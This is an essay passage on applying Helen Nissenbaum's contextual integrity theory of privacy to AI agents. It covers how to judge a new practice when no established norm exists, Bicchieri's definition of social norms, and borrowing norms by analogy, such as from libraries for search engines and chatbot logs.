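# Contextual integrity and AI agents: existing norms in contexts where none have formed

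## How contextual integrity judges a new practice

Contextual integrity is a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social setting. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), mainly to address the surveillance of people in public. Theories that equated privacy with secrecy were little help there, since people in public are mostly not keeping secrets. Contextual integrity is now used well beyond philosophy. *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (Prégent, 2025), which criticises the theory, lists the US Federal Trade Commission among its users. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, using tools, accounts or messages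 to other people.

Contextual integrity starts from existing norms, but AI agents increasingly act in settings that have few. This problem is easier to see after looking at a case with many norms.

Suppose a physician sells her patients' records to a marketing firm that wants to find buyers for a new drug. Patients who learn of it will be angry about the sale and the new recipient, even though the records were never strictly secret. The physician, the nurse, the laboratory and the bookkeeper already had them.

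Nissenbaum calls health care a context, meaning a recognisable sphere of social life with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Education and banking are also contexts. People in a physician's office act as patients, physicians, nurses or receptionists, and each role brings expectations about what its holder does and how others respond. In *Privacy in Context*, a short early essay with the same title as her later book, Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital and describes only the roles and the usual behaviour. She argues that the audience could make no sense of the report without knowing that hospitals exist to relieve illness and promote health.

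These ends are the contextual purposes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) called them the essence of a context and conceded that she had not stressed them enough before. She also acknowledged that people disagree about them. Nearly everyone agrees that medicine should cure disease, but people dispute whether prevention matters more than cure, and whether care should go to those who need it regardless of what they can pay.

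In contextual integrity, "norm" is a broad term that covers laws, professional codes and unwritten habits. Norms may differ between countries and decades. An entrenched norm is one that people in a context already follow and expect each other to follow. Medical confidentiality is among the most entrenched, since physicians have sworn to it for centuries. A context doesn't depend on location, so a physician who telephones a patient from a train is still practising medicine, and the same norms apply.

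### The five parameters

Norms about information have a fixed structure. Each specifies whom the information is about (the subject), who passes it on (the sender), who gets it (the recipient), what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. For the physician the values look like this:

| Parameter | A flow that the entrenched norm allows | The sale |
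|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient | The same patient |
| Sender | The physician | The physician |
| Recipient | A specialist treating that patient | A marketing firm |
| Type of information | Diagnoses, test results, prescriptions | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | For money |

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Consent is one example, and notice-and-consent forms on the web are designed as if it were the only one that counts. Nissenbaum lists many others, including notice, confidentiality, reciprocity, legal compulsion, buying, and selling. Reciprocity accounts for a case that secrecy theories handle badly. Two strangers on a street can see each other, but people on a street camera's feed cannot see who is watching them.

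In 2004, Nissenbaum had two kinds of norm, one for which information it is appropriate to reveal and another for how that information may then be passed on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates the first kind with a patient, for whom it is appropriate to discuss her physical condition with a doctor but not her salary. Later attempts to formalize the theory showed that both kinds worked as parameters of a single norm, and Nissenbaum merged them.

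A description that omits a parameter is ambiguous. Nissenbaum supports this with two large survey experiments that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of data practices. Their judgments varied with all five parameters, and the results suggested that people interpret incomplete descriptions differently. It is still an open question whether five is the right number. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was leaning toward his view. A use parameter would distinguish a firm that buys patient records to sell drugs from one that buys them to study side effects.

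### The decision procedure

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, excerpted online by the US university networking consortium Internet2, sets out nine steps for judging a new practice. *Contextual Integrity*, a 2026 online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, reduces them to five: identify the context, describe the flow, find the norm, compare the flow with the norm, and evaluate if necessary.

The first step, identifying the context, can change the judgment. Here the context to start from is health care, because the patients disclosed their symptoms to the physician as a physician, and the marketing firm could buy the records only because they had done so. A physician defending the sale might instead place it in commerce, where firms buy and sell customer lists every day. The 2010 book recommends naming the context at a familiar level of generality and then checking for smaller ones nested inside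 it, such as a teaching hospital, which may have its own customs about who sees a patient's chart.

The evaluator then describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norm that governs flows of that kind, and compares the two. This work is dull, but much of the theory's practical value lies in it, because it reveals changes that defenders of a new practice could otherwise deny. Nissenbaum's early essay, for example, compares paying a toll in cash with paying by electronic tag. A toll collector taking cash saw a passing car, did not know the driver and soon forgot both. The tag sends an identity number to a central database that also holds past trips and credit card details, and many people besides the collector can consult it. Without this comparison, one could argue that drivers lost nothing when toll roads adopted the tags, since they had always been in public view.

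The comparison has three possible outcomes. The first is conformance, where the flow matches the norm, as when the physician sends a test result in confidence to the specialist. The practice then stands and the analysis ends. The second is a breach, where the flow departs from the norm, as the sale does. Nissenbaum calls this a prima facie violation, meaning that the practice is suspect until somebody has evaluated it. The third is a gap ("lacuna" in the glossary), where no norm covers the flow, either because the existing norms are incomplete or because the practice is genuinely novel. After a breach or a gap, the evaluator goes on to the fifth step.

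The theory's definition of privacy is stricter than this procedure. In 2019 Nissenbaum required that flows conform to *legitimate* norms, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) counts a norm as legitimate insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its context. The glossary's procedure doesn't check a norm's legitimacy once a flow conforms to it, so a practice that follows an illegitimate norm can pass without meeting the definition.

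### The evaluation stage

Evaluation has three layers. The first considers the benefits, harms, risks and shifts in power for everyone the practice affects. Patients whose diagnoses get out may face embarrassment, discrimination and worse job prospects. The marketing firm finds customers, the physician earns a fee, and a few patients may hear of a drug that helps them. Nissenbaum observes that many privacy disputes consider only these kinds of effects.

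The second layer consists of general moral and political values, such as autonomy, fairness, liberty and democracy. If a physician secretly sold what her patients told her, the sale could be unfair even if no patient was measurably harmed, because she would profit from their information without giving them a say.

The third layer, which concerns contextual purposes, sets the theory apart. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their physicians, move from doctor to doctor or stay away. This harms their own health and, with infectious disease, other people's. The sale therefore undermines the purpose of health care, which counts against it even if the benefits and harms weighed in the first layer are equal.

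The purposes of a context can also justify overriding a patient's wishes. Physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials even if the patient objects, and Nissenbaum accepts this departure from confidentiality. In her 2010 book, she argues that reporting supports the values of health care itself, and she expressly declines to justify it by a general trade-off between patients' interests and everyone else's. Voting norms also depend on purpose. Secret ballots give the chief executive and the mail clerk an equal voice. Legislators vote openly because their role is to represent others and answer for it, even though secrecy would protect them too from intimidation and bribery.

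It is less clear how to combine the layers. The 2010 book had only two evaluation steps, one for harms and general values together and one for contextual purposes, and Nissenbaum asked evaluators to interpret the general values in light of the contextual ones. Neither that version nor the later ones assign weights. In the early essay she wrote that a threat to contextual ends must weigh heavily against a change, whatever its benefits, which suggests a ranking but doesn't fully specify one. The physician's sale of records is hard to defend at any layer, so the weighting hardly matters in that case.

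### The presumption

When a new practice breaches an entrenched norm, the norm stands until somebody gives good reasons for departing from it. Nissenbaum (2004) originally defended this presumption by arguing that the entrenched norms of a context represent a "settled rationale", which people ought to protect "unless powerful reasons support change". In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) quotes this sentence to explain why a later approach that follows Nissenbaum's is conservative.

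The early essay's reasoning is that contexts evolve, sometimes over very long periods and by accident as well as intention, but their norms still frequently promote the context's ends, and a change can upset a balance that took a long time to form. The 2010 book gives voting as an example. Existing practices are imperfect, but they more or less keep ballots confidential, produce an accurate count and protect voters from coercion. A new voting technology may improve one of these while making another worse. By 2019 Nissenbaum was describing entrenched norms as a "settled accommodation" of diverse interests and of the ends of society and the context. This argument is somewhat different, because a rationale is a reason for the norm, whereas an accommodation is a compromise that the parties can live with, and it can deserve respect even if nobody would call it the best possible rule.

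Nissenbaum has always admitted that this makes the theory conservative, but only up to a point. In the early essay, a violation is a "warning signal" that calls for investigation, and the evaluator may end up embracing the change.

The strength of the presumption varies between texts. "Powerful reasons" sounds demanding. The 2010 book requires a demonstration that the new practice is morally superior. In the 2019 article, the evaluator recommends whichever practice is morally better, so a modest advantage might be enough. On any of these readings, the old norm stands if the two are equally good. The strength of the presumption matters little for the sale of records, which would be rejected anyway. It would matter for a physician who shared them with medical researchers without asking, because the benefits are real and the harms hard to estimate. The physician would then have to justify the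 sharing.

### From information to other actions

AI agents buy, promise and persuade as well as pass on information. Contextual integrity can cover these actions because Engelmann and Nissenbaum treat informational norms as a subset of the norms that govern behaviour in a context. A physician, for example, must keep records confidential and must not prescribe a drug in return for payment from its maker, and both norms serve the purposes of health care. The theory's five parameters need some changes, because describing a purchase or a promise means specifying who acts, in what role, towards whom, for whom and on what terms. The sequence of steps still applies, and Elizabeth O'Neill works out a general version of it in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022). Applying the theory to these actions is still an extension of it, and tests of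 AI agents have tended to cover only information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that operate computer applications, which measures whether a cooperative agent includes more information in its output than the context warrants when no attacker is involved. A test of whether an agent bargains fairly would have to start from other norms.

### When the third step comes up empty

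The third step is easy for the physician because anyone can state the norm about patient records. For AI agents, there is often no established norm to start from. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia and conclude that the relevant contexts, norms and values may be difficult to identify in advance. They describe a split between those who would discard the theory and those who would keep its underlying intuition but change how people apply it. Prégent also points to new contexts in which norms are "flaky, or absent".

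If the third step finds no norm, the fourth step has nothing to compare the practice with, and the presumption has nothing to protect. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge in a footnote that the appropriateness of a flow may then be indeterminate. In the next footnote, they add that a flow can be legitimate or illegitimate even without an entrenched norm.

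## When a situation is new enough that no norm covers it

People call AI agents new for several reasons, and only some of these mean that an evaluator will find no norm. A bank's website, a social network and an AI system that takes notes in a clinic have all counted as new technology, but they pose different problems for contextual integrity.

### Five kinds of novelty

The mildest kind is an old activity in a new medium, such as online banking. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that customers can reasonably expect the same rules about their information whether they bank online, by telephone or at a branch. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission writes those rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Online banking also generates information that the rules don't explicitly mention, such as a customer's IP address and the record of her clicks. Nissenbaum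 would extend the existing norm to this information, rather than invent a new one, by holding it to the standards that guided financial privacy in the first place.

A new actor can also enter an old context. An AI note-taker in a clinic listens to the consultation and drafts the medical record. The patient, the physician and the norm of confidentiality are still there, but a software company may now receive the conversation. The flow probably conforms to the norm if the software works only for the clinic, as a human scribe would, but probably not if the company keeps the recordings to improve its products. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises research on a related system, a voice assistant for older patients at home that might become part of clinical work. The researchers note that companies originally designed many such assistants for consumers,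 which makes it less clear who is accountable in a medical setting and which flows are appropriate.

Social networks mix several contexts. Nissenbaum describes time on Facebook as a blend of intimate and home life, friendship, political association and work. A photograph from a party may reach a user's friends and her manager at the same time. Here the evaluator has too many norms, because friends, colleagues and political allies each have their own, and must decide which one governs the photograph.

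Nissenbaum's example of a true gap is a politician's website that lets citizens "talk back". She argues that no rules existed beforehand for the digital traces visitors leave there, and she would derive a norm from the purpose of frank political discussion. Researchers differ on how to treat a gap before a norm forms. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary lists it separately from a breach, but *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* (Franchi, Choksi and colleagues, 2026), which Nissenbaum also co-wrote, counts any novel flow that established norms don't support as a prima facie violation. This reading makes the theory much more conservative because it treats every unprecedented practice as suspect.

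Finally, a technology can change the norms themselves. Chanenson and Chetty, whose work the symposium report also covers, interviewed nineteen high school students about the software their schools require. Most were comfortable with software collecting academic data, but about half were uneasy about monitoring tools such as device tracking. The researchers caution that some of the apparent acceptance may be compliance, because students often can't refuse. If these students later regard such software as normal, their required use of it will have helped shape the norms people use to judge it.

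### A test for whether a norm exists

To distinguish a gap from a norm that is merely hard to see, one needs a definition of a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri supplies one for social norms, which she distinguishes from laws and from moral rules. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

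1. Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. Each prefers to follow R in S on condition that she believes both that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect her to follow it.

Bicchieri calls beliefs about what others do "empirical expectations" and beliefs about what others think one ought to do "normative expectations". For some people, normative expectations must include the possibility of sanctions, which may be as mild as gossip.

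A person wants to follow the rule only on condition that she believes others follow it and expect her to. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, contrasts this with using an umbrella. Nearly everyone uses one in the rain, but each person would do so whatever the neighbours did, so it is a custom and not a norm. A fashion for high heels does depend on what others wear, but nobody needs to demand that a woman follow it. Bicchieri calls it a descriptive norm because it rests on empirical expectations alone.

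Bicchieri uses a game to show why expectations matter. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and likes being the only cooperator least. She therefore cooperates if she expects the other player to, and otherwise defects.

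In a new setting, even people with these preferences may have no grounds for the expectation. Bicchieri writes that empirical expectations come from observing what others do over a long period. *Diagnosing Norms* adds that people can also learn how others behave from a trusted source, so a norm can sometimes form without years of observation.

A rule can be a norm even if people aren't currently following it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. Their evasions make sense only if they recognised a norm of reciprocity. An evaluator who only counted acts of reciprocity would have missed the norm.

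The test covers only social norms, while Nissenbaum's contextual integrity also counts laws and professional codes as norms, so a practice that falls under no social norm may still be illegal. A norm can also pass the test without being legitimate. Bicchieri describes how women may all follow a rule about veiling that most of them dislike, because each takes the others' compliance as a sign that they believe in it.

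### Two cases

A clinic that is about to install an AI note-taker already has a rule that clinicians don't share what patients tell them with outsiders. The clinicians know the rule and have seen colleagues keep it. They also believe that patients and colleagues expect them to keep it and would object to a breach. It is harder to establish that their preference for keeping it is conditional on what others do and expect. Some clinicians would keep confidences whatever anyone else did, and Bicchieri would call that a moral rule. But others would plausibly become laxer if they learned that every practice in town sold its records and no patient minded. If there are enough of them, the rule already passes Bicchieri's test for a social norm. The clinic then only has to work out how that norm applies to a software company.

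The same conditions give a different result for the rule that employees should tell colleagues when AI helped with their work. A study of this question that Kaushik, Ali and Aviv presented at the symposium starts with a newly hired software engineer who gets no guidance on disclosure during onboarding. She doesn't know of any rule, so the first condition fails. She can't easily form empirical expectations either, because undisclosed use is usually invisible. The researchers also discussed evidence that workers who admit to using AI may seem less competent to others, with penalties that differ by gender. The sanctions she can expect may therefore discourage disclosure.

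This suggests that workplaces like hers have no general norm of disclosure yet. A particular team could still have one, since Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population. If everyone on the team labels AI-written code and complains when a colleague doesn't, the engineer will soon learn the rule.

### Surveys, statutes and model judgements

Kaushik, Ali and Aviv also surveyed 600 people using vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that vary one detail at a time. The details were who learned of the AI use, what the task was for and how much the AI had done. Respondents can rate such descriptions whether or not a norm exists. Their ratings may reflect what they would like, or which norm they would accept, without showing that people expect each other to follow it.

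People's own attitudes can differ widely from what they expect of others. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of their own attitudes would have missed this expectation. To detect a norm of disclosure, researchers would need to ask employees what their colleagues do, what their colleagues think they should do, and whether they would still disclose if those answers changed.

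In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) found the same problem in nine works that used contextual integrity to evaluate language models. They concluded that all nine relied on substitutes for privacy norms. In one, eight annotators judged whether information flows were appropriate. In another, some of the authors made the judgements themselves, though they acknowledged that these might not reflect norms. None of the nine mentioned the theory's evaluation stage. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys, but only as a starting point for further investigation.

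Several of the nine works used statutes, especially HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a legal flow can still violate people's expectations. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be lawful and still violate the stranger's privacy. People can also accept what the law forbids, as in Bicchieri's example of a society whose members widely bribe officials and tolerate bribery despite laws against it. An evaluator can't ignore a statute that covers an AI agent, but the statute alone doesn't show that people in the context have formed the expectations it describes.

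A language model's judgement is weaker evidence still. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that models change their answers about whether a flow is appropriate when researchers paraphrase the question or reorder the options. A model that tends to pick the first option might approve a flow because "appropriate" came first. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the question in many forms and taking the majority answer. But a stable answer may only reflect regularities in the training data, and the model can give one even if nobody in the relevant population has formed an expectation.

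Franchi and colleagues tried to give models better material to reason from. They used a language model to extract 11,498 norms and 1,241 information flows from ten novels, including *Middlemarch* and *1984*. They then trained other models on this material, first to imitate worked examples and then with rewards for good reasoning. Half of the reward depended on whether a judge model found the reasoning consistent with the novel's norms. For each flow, the system gave the judge the three most similar norms from the novel. A search like this can return three norms even when none is close, so the judge has to detect when none applies.

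The best model from the second stage scored highest on a test of HIPAA compliance and correlated most strongly with crowdsourced privacy expectations. These results are useful, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would call both measures substitutes for norms. The first stage made models more inclined to withhold information without making their judgements more correct. Where no norm exists, such a model could refuse to share something and appear to be respecting one. The researchers also checked 50 random cases from one benchmark by hand and found that in 40% of them the judge model had wrongly assessed at least one of the three versions being compared. They left novel flows without established norms to future work.

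### The case that AI is seldom new ground

The test can also show that a setting has more norms than its newcomers assume. Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that the internet is not a single separate context, at a time when many people still spoke of "online privacy" as if being online were a place with its own rules. People use the internet to bank, worship, study, look for work and talk to friends, and these activities remain tied to the same parts of social life as before. She compared the technology's influence to that of gravity, which constrains human activity but leaves plenty of room for variation.

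She also argued that commerce should not set the rules for the internet just because companies own most of it. People pay for medical care and private education without agreeing that only market norms apply to those services. A company that calls its website a bank, a university or a medical center invites the public to judge it by the norms of that institution.

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, extends this argument to AI and to norms that do not concern information, such as professional best practices and standards of evidence. He argues that describing AI as new moral territory does harm in two ways. First, it draws ethicists and policymakers towards writing new principles (one review found two hundred sets) and away from the norms that already govern medicine or journalism. Second, it gives developers an excuse to treat the norms of medicine as external rules that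 somebody must first justify applying to them, when those norms would bind them from the start if a diagnostic system were understood as a new element within medicine.

Mental health care is Mussgnug's main example. Companies offer chatbots that promise help comparable to therapy, and some have shared what users disclose with marketers. Even the nonprofit Crisis Text Line drew criticism for sharing user data with a for-profit spin-off. Therapists have long-standing norms against sharing what patients disclose. Mussgnug notes that authorities haven't enforced HIPAA against mental health AI systems, but patients still expect confidentiality from a service that presents itself as therapy.

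His second concern is diagnosis. Psychiatrists are supposed to rule out alternative conditions one by one and weigh the benefits of an early diagnosis against the harm of a wrong or stigmatising label. A chatbot that suggests a condition to a user can bypass this process. Mussgnug describes patients who arrive already convinced of a diagnosis and want only confirmation and medication, which makes a proper assessment difficult. No privacy rule would cover this problem, because it concerns how people reach a diagnosis, not where information goes.

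These examples are convincing evidence that old norms apply to some new products, but weaker evidence that calling AI uncharted territory causes developers to ignore those norms. A company might sell users' disclosures because it is profitable, regardless of what ethicists write about AI. Mussgnug claims only that such talk can contribute to the disregard and make it seem legitimate.

General-purpose models are a harder case for Mussgnug, because a single system may help with homework, investments and grief. He replies that a model's responsibilities grow with its range of uses. A person who works in finance, attends church and visits friends must follow the norms of each setting, and he asks the same of a general-purpose model. He suggests that developers could make the model adapt to its context, train separate versions for different contexts, or prohibit some uses. He admits that this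 is "a tall order".

The reply identifies who is responsible, but it assumes that somebody can tell which context the model is in. This is easy for an app that advertises therapy, but harder for a general chatbot when a user moves from discussing a work problem to describing her depression. Mussgnug also limits his argument to the AI that most ethicists were studying in January 2025, which he describes as mainly task-specific. He accepts that autonomous general intelligence might require us to fundamentally rethink norms.

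### The disagreement in Valencia

The experts who met in Valencia from 11 to 13 March 2026 had more autonomous systems in mind. Their introductory session used OpenClaw, an agent that acts with considerable independence, as its example. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the participants did not settle whether researchers should revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. Those who would discard it argued that AI agents don't yet operate in a space with well-defined norms, so there is nothing to reason from. The published account is evidence that experts disagree, but it doesn't give the number who wanted to discard the theory or adapt it, so we can't tell where most of them stand.

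Jenkins and colleagues conclude that new theoretical work is needed, and they propose an "agentic AI context". This groups activities by the technology people use for them, which resembles the approach Nissenbaum resisted for the internet. At the PrivaCI symposium three months later, where she sat on the opening panel, participants agreed that agents make it harder to tell who is sending information, who is receiving it and whose interests the agent serves. But the symposium report concludes that these difficulties may not be entirely new.

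The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of novelty in mind. Nissenbaum and Mussgnug mostly discuss old activities in new media and new actors in old contexts, where a norm will often exist by Bicchieri's test. The participants who wanted to replace the theory were thinking of situations that no norm covers. Jenkins and colleagues add two other reasons for doubt: agents may work in many contexts at once, and they help shape the norms by which people would judge them.

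The two sides do disagree about mixed contexts. Suppose an agent arranges a user's medical leave, which involves dealing with her clinic, her employer and her insurer. All three already have norms, as Mussgnug would point out. But the agent may also remember each exchange and draw on it in the next, and the norms of the clinic and the insurer may not settle what information a shared assistant can carry between them. An evaluator could find established norms for most of the task but none for passing information between the contexts.

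Mussgnug's argument is least useful where agents change the norms, a possibility he mentions only briefly. Empirical expectations, in Bicchieri's sense, depend on what people see others do. If agents come to handle most bookings and negotiations, people will increasingly observe agents' behaviour, and a rule could become a norm because of choices the agents' developers made.

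## Borrowing norms from a similar context

An evaluator who finds no norm for a new practice can borrow the norms of an older activity that resembles it. Nissenbaum recommended this in 2011 for online services with no obvious offline counterpart, and advised matching activities by "function or purpose" rather than by the actions people perform. For a search engine, it is more useful to ask what people are trying to accomplish when they search than to compare typing a query to filling in a form. People fill in forms for so many reasons that the comparison helps little in deciding who should see the query.

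People reasoned this way long before the internet. In 1925 Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury Secretary, compared filing an honest tax return to confiding in a lawyer, because in both cases the information is kept confidential. Nissenbaum quotes him in arguing that the traces people leave when they file taxes online deserve the same protection as paper returns. She also compares Amazon, which began as an online-only bookshop, to a Pennsylvania bookshop that opened in 1745. Once Amazon started renting out films, she thought it should follow a 1988 US video rental privacy law, although she wasn't sure the law covered online shops.

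### Search engines and libraries

Search engines are a harder case, because nothing quite like them existed before. Nissenbaum compares them to libraries, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use search engines to do research, find information and explore ideas.
2. People use library catalogues and reference books for the same purposes.
3. Libraries keep records of what their patrons look up confidential, and many delete them promptly.
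4. They do so because people inquire more freely when nobody is watching.
5. If a norm protects a purpose in one activity, it should also govern other activities with that purpose, unless some difference between them removes the reason for it.
6. No difference between search engines and libraries removes the reason for confidentiality.
7. Therefore, search companies should keep search histories confidential and delete them promptly.

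Nissenbaum leaves steps 5 and 6 implicit. She recommends deletion because a company that has deleted its records can't leak them, hand them to the authorities or be tempted to sell them. She also says her conclusion depends on whether she is right about how people use search engines. People search for cheap shoes as well as for knowledge, so the first premise is only partly true.

### Whether norms keep their authority elsewhere

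Prégent denies that a norm can move from one activity to another like this. The confidentiality of borrowing records has authority in libraries because it developed there and fits their purposes. She argues that it has no comparable authority on the web, and that an evaluator who applies it there abandons the theory's reason for respecting it. She calls this the problem of invalid comparison. She would forbid comparisons between two contexts, but would let an evaluator use a library's rules for paper records to judge its switch to a computer, since the context stays the same.

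The dispute is partly about how much Nissenbaum claimed. Prégent quotes her 2010 book as calling the library a "complete comparison point" for web search. The legal scholar Diamantis, who also criticizes the theory, quotes more of the sentence in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, and the fuller wording is more modest, calling the library "a plausible if not complete comparison point".

Prégent's objection is strongest if a norm deserves respect as a settled accommodation, which is how Nissenbaum described entrenched norms in 2019. Online advertisers took no part in any compromise over library records, so they have little reason to feel bound by one. The objection is weaker if the norm deserves respect for its rationale. If people read more freely when nobody is watching, they do so both in a library and on a company's website. An evaluator who borrows the norm can then rely on the reason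 for it, but not on the expectations that built up around it in libraries.

Prégent also treats the library and the web as two contexts, whereas Nissenbaum denies that the internet is a context. Libraries and search engines could instead be seen as institutions within one context, inquiry, just as hospitals and telephone consultations both belong to health care. The comparison would then stay within that context. But this answer may be too easy, because an evaluator can nearly always describe a context broadly enough to include whatever she wants to compare.

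Forbidding these comparisons would also leave a company with no norms to follow if its product fitted no existing context. Mussgnug has already complained that developers use novelty as an excuse to disregard the norms that do apply to them.

### Choosing among rival norms

Even if an evaluator may borrow norms from the library, she still has to decide which ones. Prégent calls this the problem of the prevailing norm. The Library Bill of Rights, a professional statement of principles, supports strict confidentiality, but the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave the government access to library records. Someone who put security first could have chosen the Act as the prevailing norm and concluded that search companies may share search histories with the state. Prégent follows the sociologist James Rule in doubting that reasonable people with different politics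 would ever agree on such a choice.

The presumption in favour of entrenched norms helps with this example because confidentiality was the older norm, and the PATRIOT Act was a departure from it that needed justifying. Zimmer (2007), in *Libraries vs. Bookstores vs. Google*, describes the American Library Association as a leading opponent of the Act, and he agreed with a reader who pointed out that all fifty states protected library patrons' privacy by statute or by an attorney general's opinion. But the presumption can't decide between two equally old norms, and a law like the PATRIOT Act could itself become entrenched if people lived with it long enough.

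Diamantis found a more awkward norm when he took his son to get a library card and had to show his driver's license. If Google is like a public library, he argues, it could demand identification before letting anyone search. Matching by function answers this, because a library needs to know who has its books, but a search engine doesn't lend anything. People can also use a public library anonymously, as Zimmer notes, as long as they don't borrow. Still, the answer depends on a judgment about why libraries ask for identification, and Diamantis expects that companies with expensive lawyers would usually win arguments about such judgments in court.

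### Choosing among rival comparisons

The choice of comparison can matter even more than the choice of norm. According to Prégent, Nissenbaum chose the library because it and the web are both public repositories of knowledge and information. Newspapers, television news and the Yellow Pages (a printed directory of businesses) also fit that description. Prégent argues that their guiding principle is openness, so an evaluator who compared search engines to them would see nothing unusual in a company tracking its users' searches.

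This example is less convincing once the evaluator fills in the theory's five parameters. Newspapers print stories and directories list businesses, but neither publishes the names of its readers. Someone who looked up a divorce lawyer in the Yellow Pages left no record of the search. If anything, the directory is a better precedent for privacy than the library is. Prégent's comparison gives the opposite result only because it switches the subject of the information from the person searching to the business she finds.

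Bookshops are a better example because the information they collect is about the reader. Zimmer compared libraries, bookshops and Google Book Search, which searches the text of scanned books. He observed that bookshops regularly collect customers' data through membership schemes and often share it with other firms. People visit bookshops and libraries for overlapping reasons, so both are reasonable comparisons for Google Book Search, but bookshop norms would permit much of what library norms forbid. Diamantis adds that Google would probably describe its users as consumers, and that advertisers and web page creators might each describe the setting differently.

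A company can also act on whichever comparison it prefers. Google announced that Google Books would follow the privacy policy for its web search, and Zimmer concluded that the web's norms of data collection would probably prevail over the library's.

### When a comparison ends the analysis too early

A poor comparison can also prevent evaluation altogether. If an evaluator borrows a permissive norm and finds that the practice conforms to it, she stops there, and nobody weighs the harms or asks whether the practice serves its purpose. Prégent therefore rejects the defence that the evaluation stage will correct bad comparisons. Van de Poel had raised a broader worry about harmful technologies that don't threaten contextual integrity, which O'Neill addressed in a 2023 reply.

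The theory already has a remedy for borrowed norms, which is to evaluate the practice itself. A practice that needs a borrowed norm has no norm of its own, so it falls into a gap, and in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary the next step for a gap is evaluation. An evaluator who follows the glossary should therefore evaluate the practice even if it conforms to the borrowed norm. She can start from the comparison, but it can't by itself show that the practice is acceptable.

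### Making comparisons harder to abuse

The best reply to Prégent is that an analogy creates only a presumption. The library comparison, for example, gives search companies a reason to keep search histories confidential until someone identifies a relevant difference or a better comparison. An evaluator can make this presumption more reliable by considering several comparisons and listing how each differs from the new practice.

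The differences matter because opposing sides can use the same comparison. Some of Google's defenders argued that its logging of book searches was no different from a reader asking a librarian for help. *Privacy on Planet Google* (Zimmer, 2008) answered them with a thought experiment about two graduate students, Libby and Netty, who lead nearly identical lives. Libby asks librarians and booksellers for help, who each learn a little about her. Netty does almost everything through Google, which builds a much more complete record of her. Libby chooses what to tell a librarian, whereas Netty must accept tracking as a condition of using the service. The librarian follows a professional code of ethics, but Google mostly follows a privacy policy it wrote itself.

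An evaluator can look for the same kinds of difference elsewhere by checking roles, dependence, power and scale. The first check is whether the recipient has the duties that made the old norm work, as a librarian does. The second is whether people can refuse the terms and still get what they need. The third is how much power the recipient has, including the power to change the rules later. Nissenbaum noted that Google had promised to keep identifiable search records separate from its other records about users, but could revoke the promise at any time. The fourth is how much the recipient can record, since a single company may learn what Libby's librarian, bookseller and broker would each know only in part. For search, all four checks suggest that Netty needs at least as much protection as a library patron, so the claim that Google is no worse than a librarian fails.

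This reply concedes much to Prégent. A borrowed norm has less authority than an entrenched one because people in the new setting don't yet expect each other to follow it, so weaker reasons should be enough to set it aside. The evaluator also has to decide which differences matter, which requires some idea of what the new practice is for. Careful evaluators may disagree about this, and listing the differences only shows where they disagree. But the comparison is still useful because, for search, it supplies a specific rule that many libraries have already tried, deleting records promptly.

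### Testing the method on an AI assistant's conversation logs

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT create a record of what their users ask and tell them. It isn't obvious which older record this most resembles. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and found that 96% used it to search for information, which makes a library search a natural comparison. But 52% asked it for advice and about a quarter used it for mental health support, and people also confide such problems in private letters. A recorded customer service call is a third possibility, since the user is talking to a company's product and the company may want the recording to improve it. (Companions and agents that run errands would need other comparisons.)

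The three comparisons imply roughly the following rules, although practices differ between companies and countries:

| What the AI company wants to do | Library search | Recorded service call | Private letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give identifiable logs to unrelated firms without telling the user | No | No | No |
| Keep the logs | No, it should delete them promptly | Yes, for a time | Yes if it is the addressee, no if it is the carrier |
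| Let staff read them | Only to help the user | Yes, to check quality | Yes if it is the addressee, no if it is the carrier |
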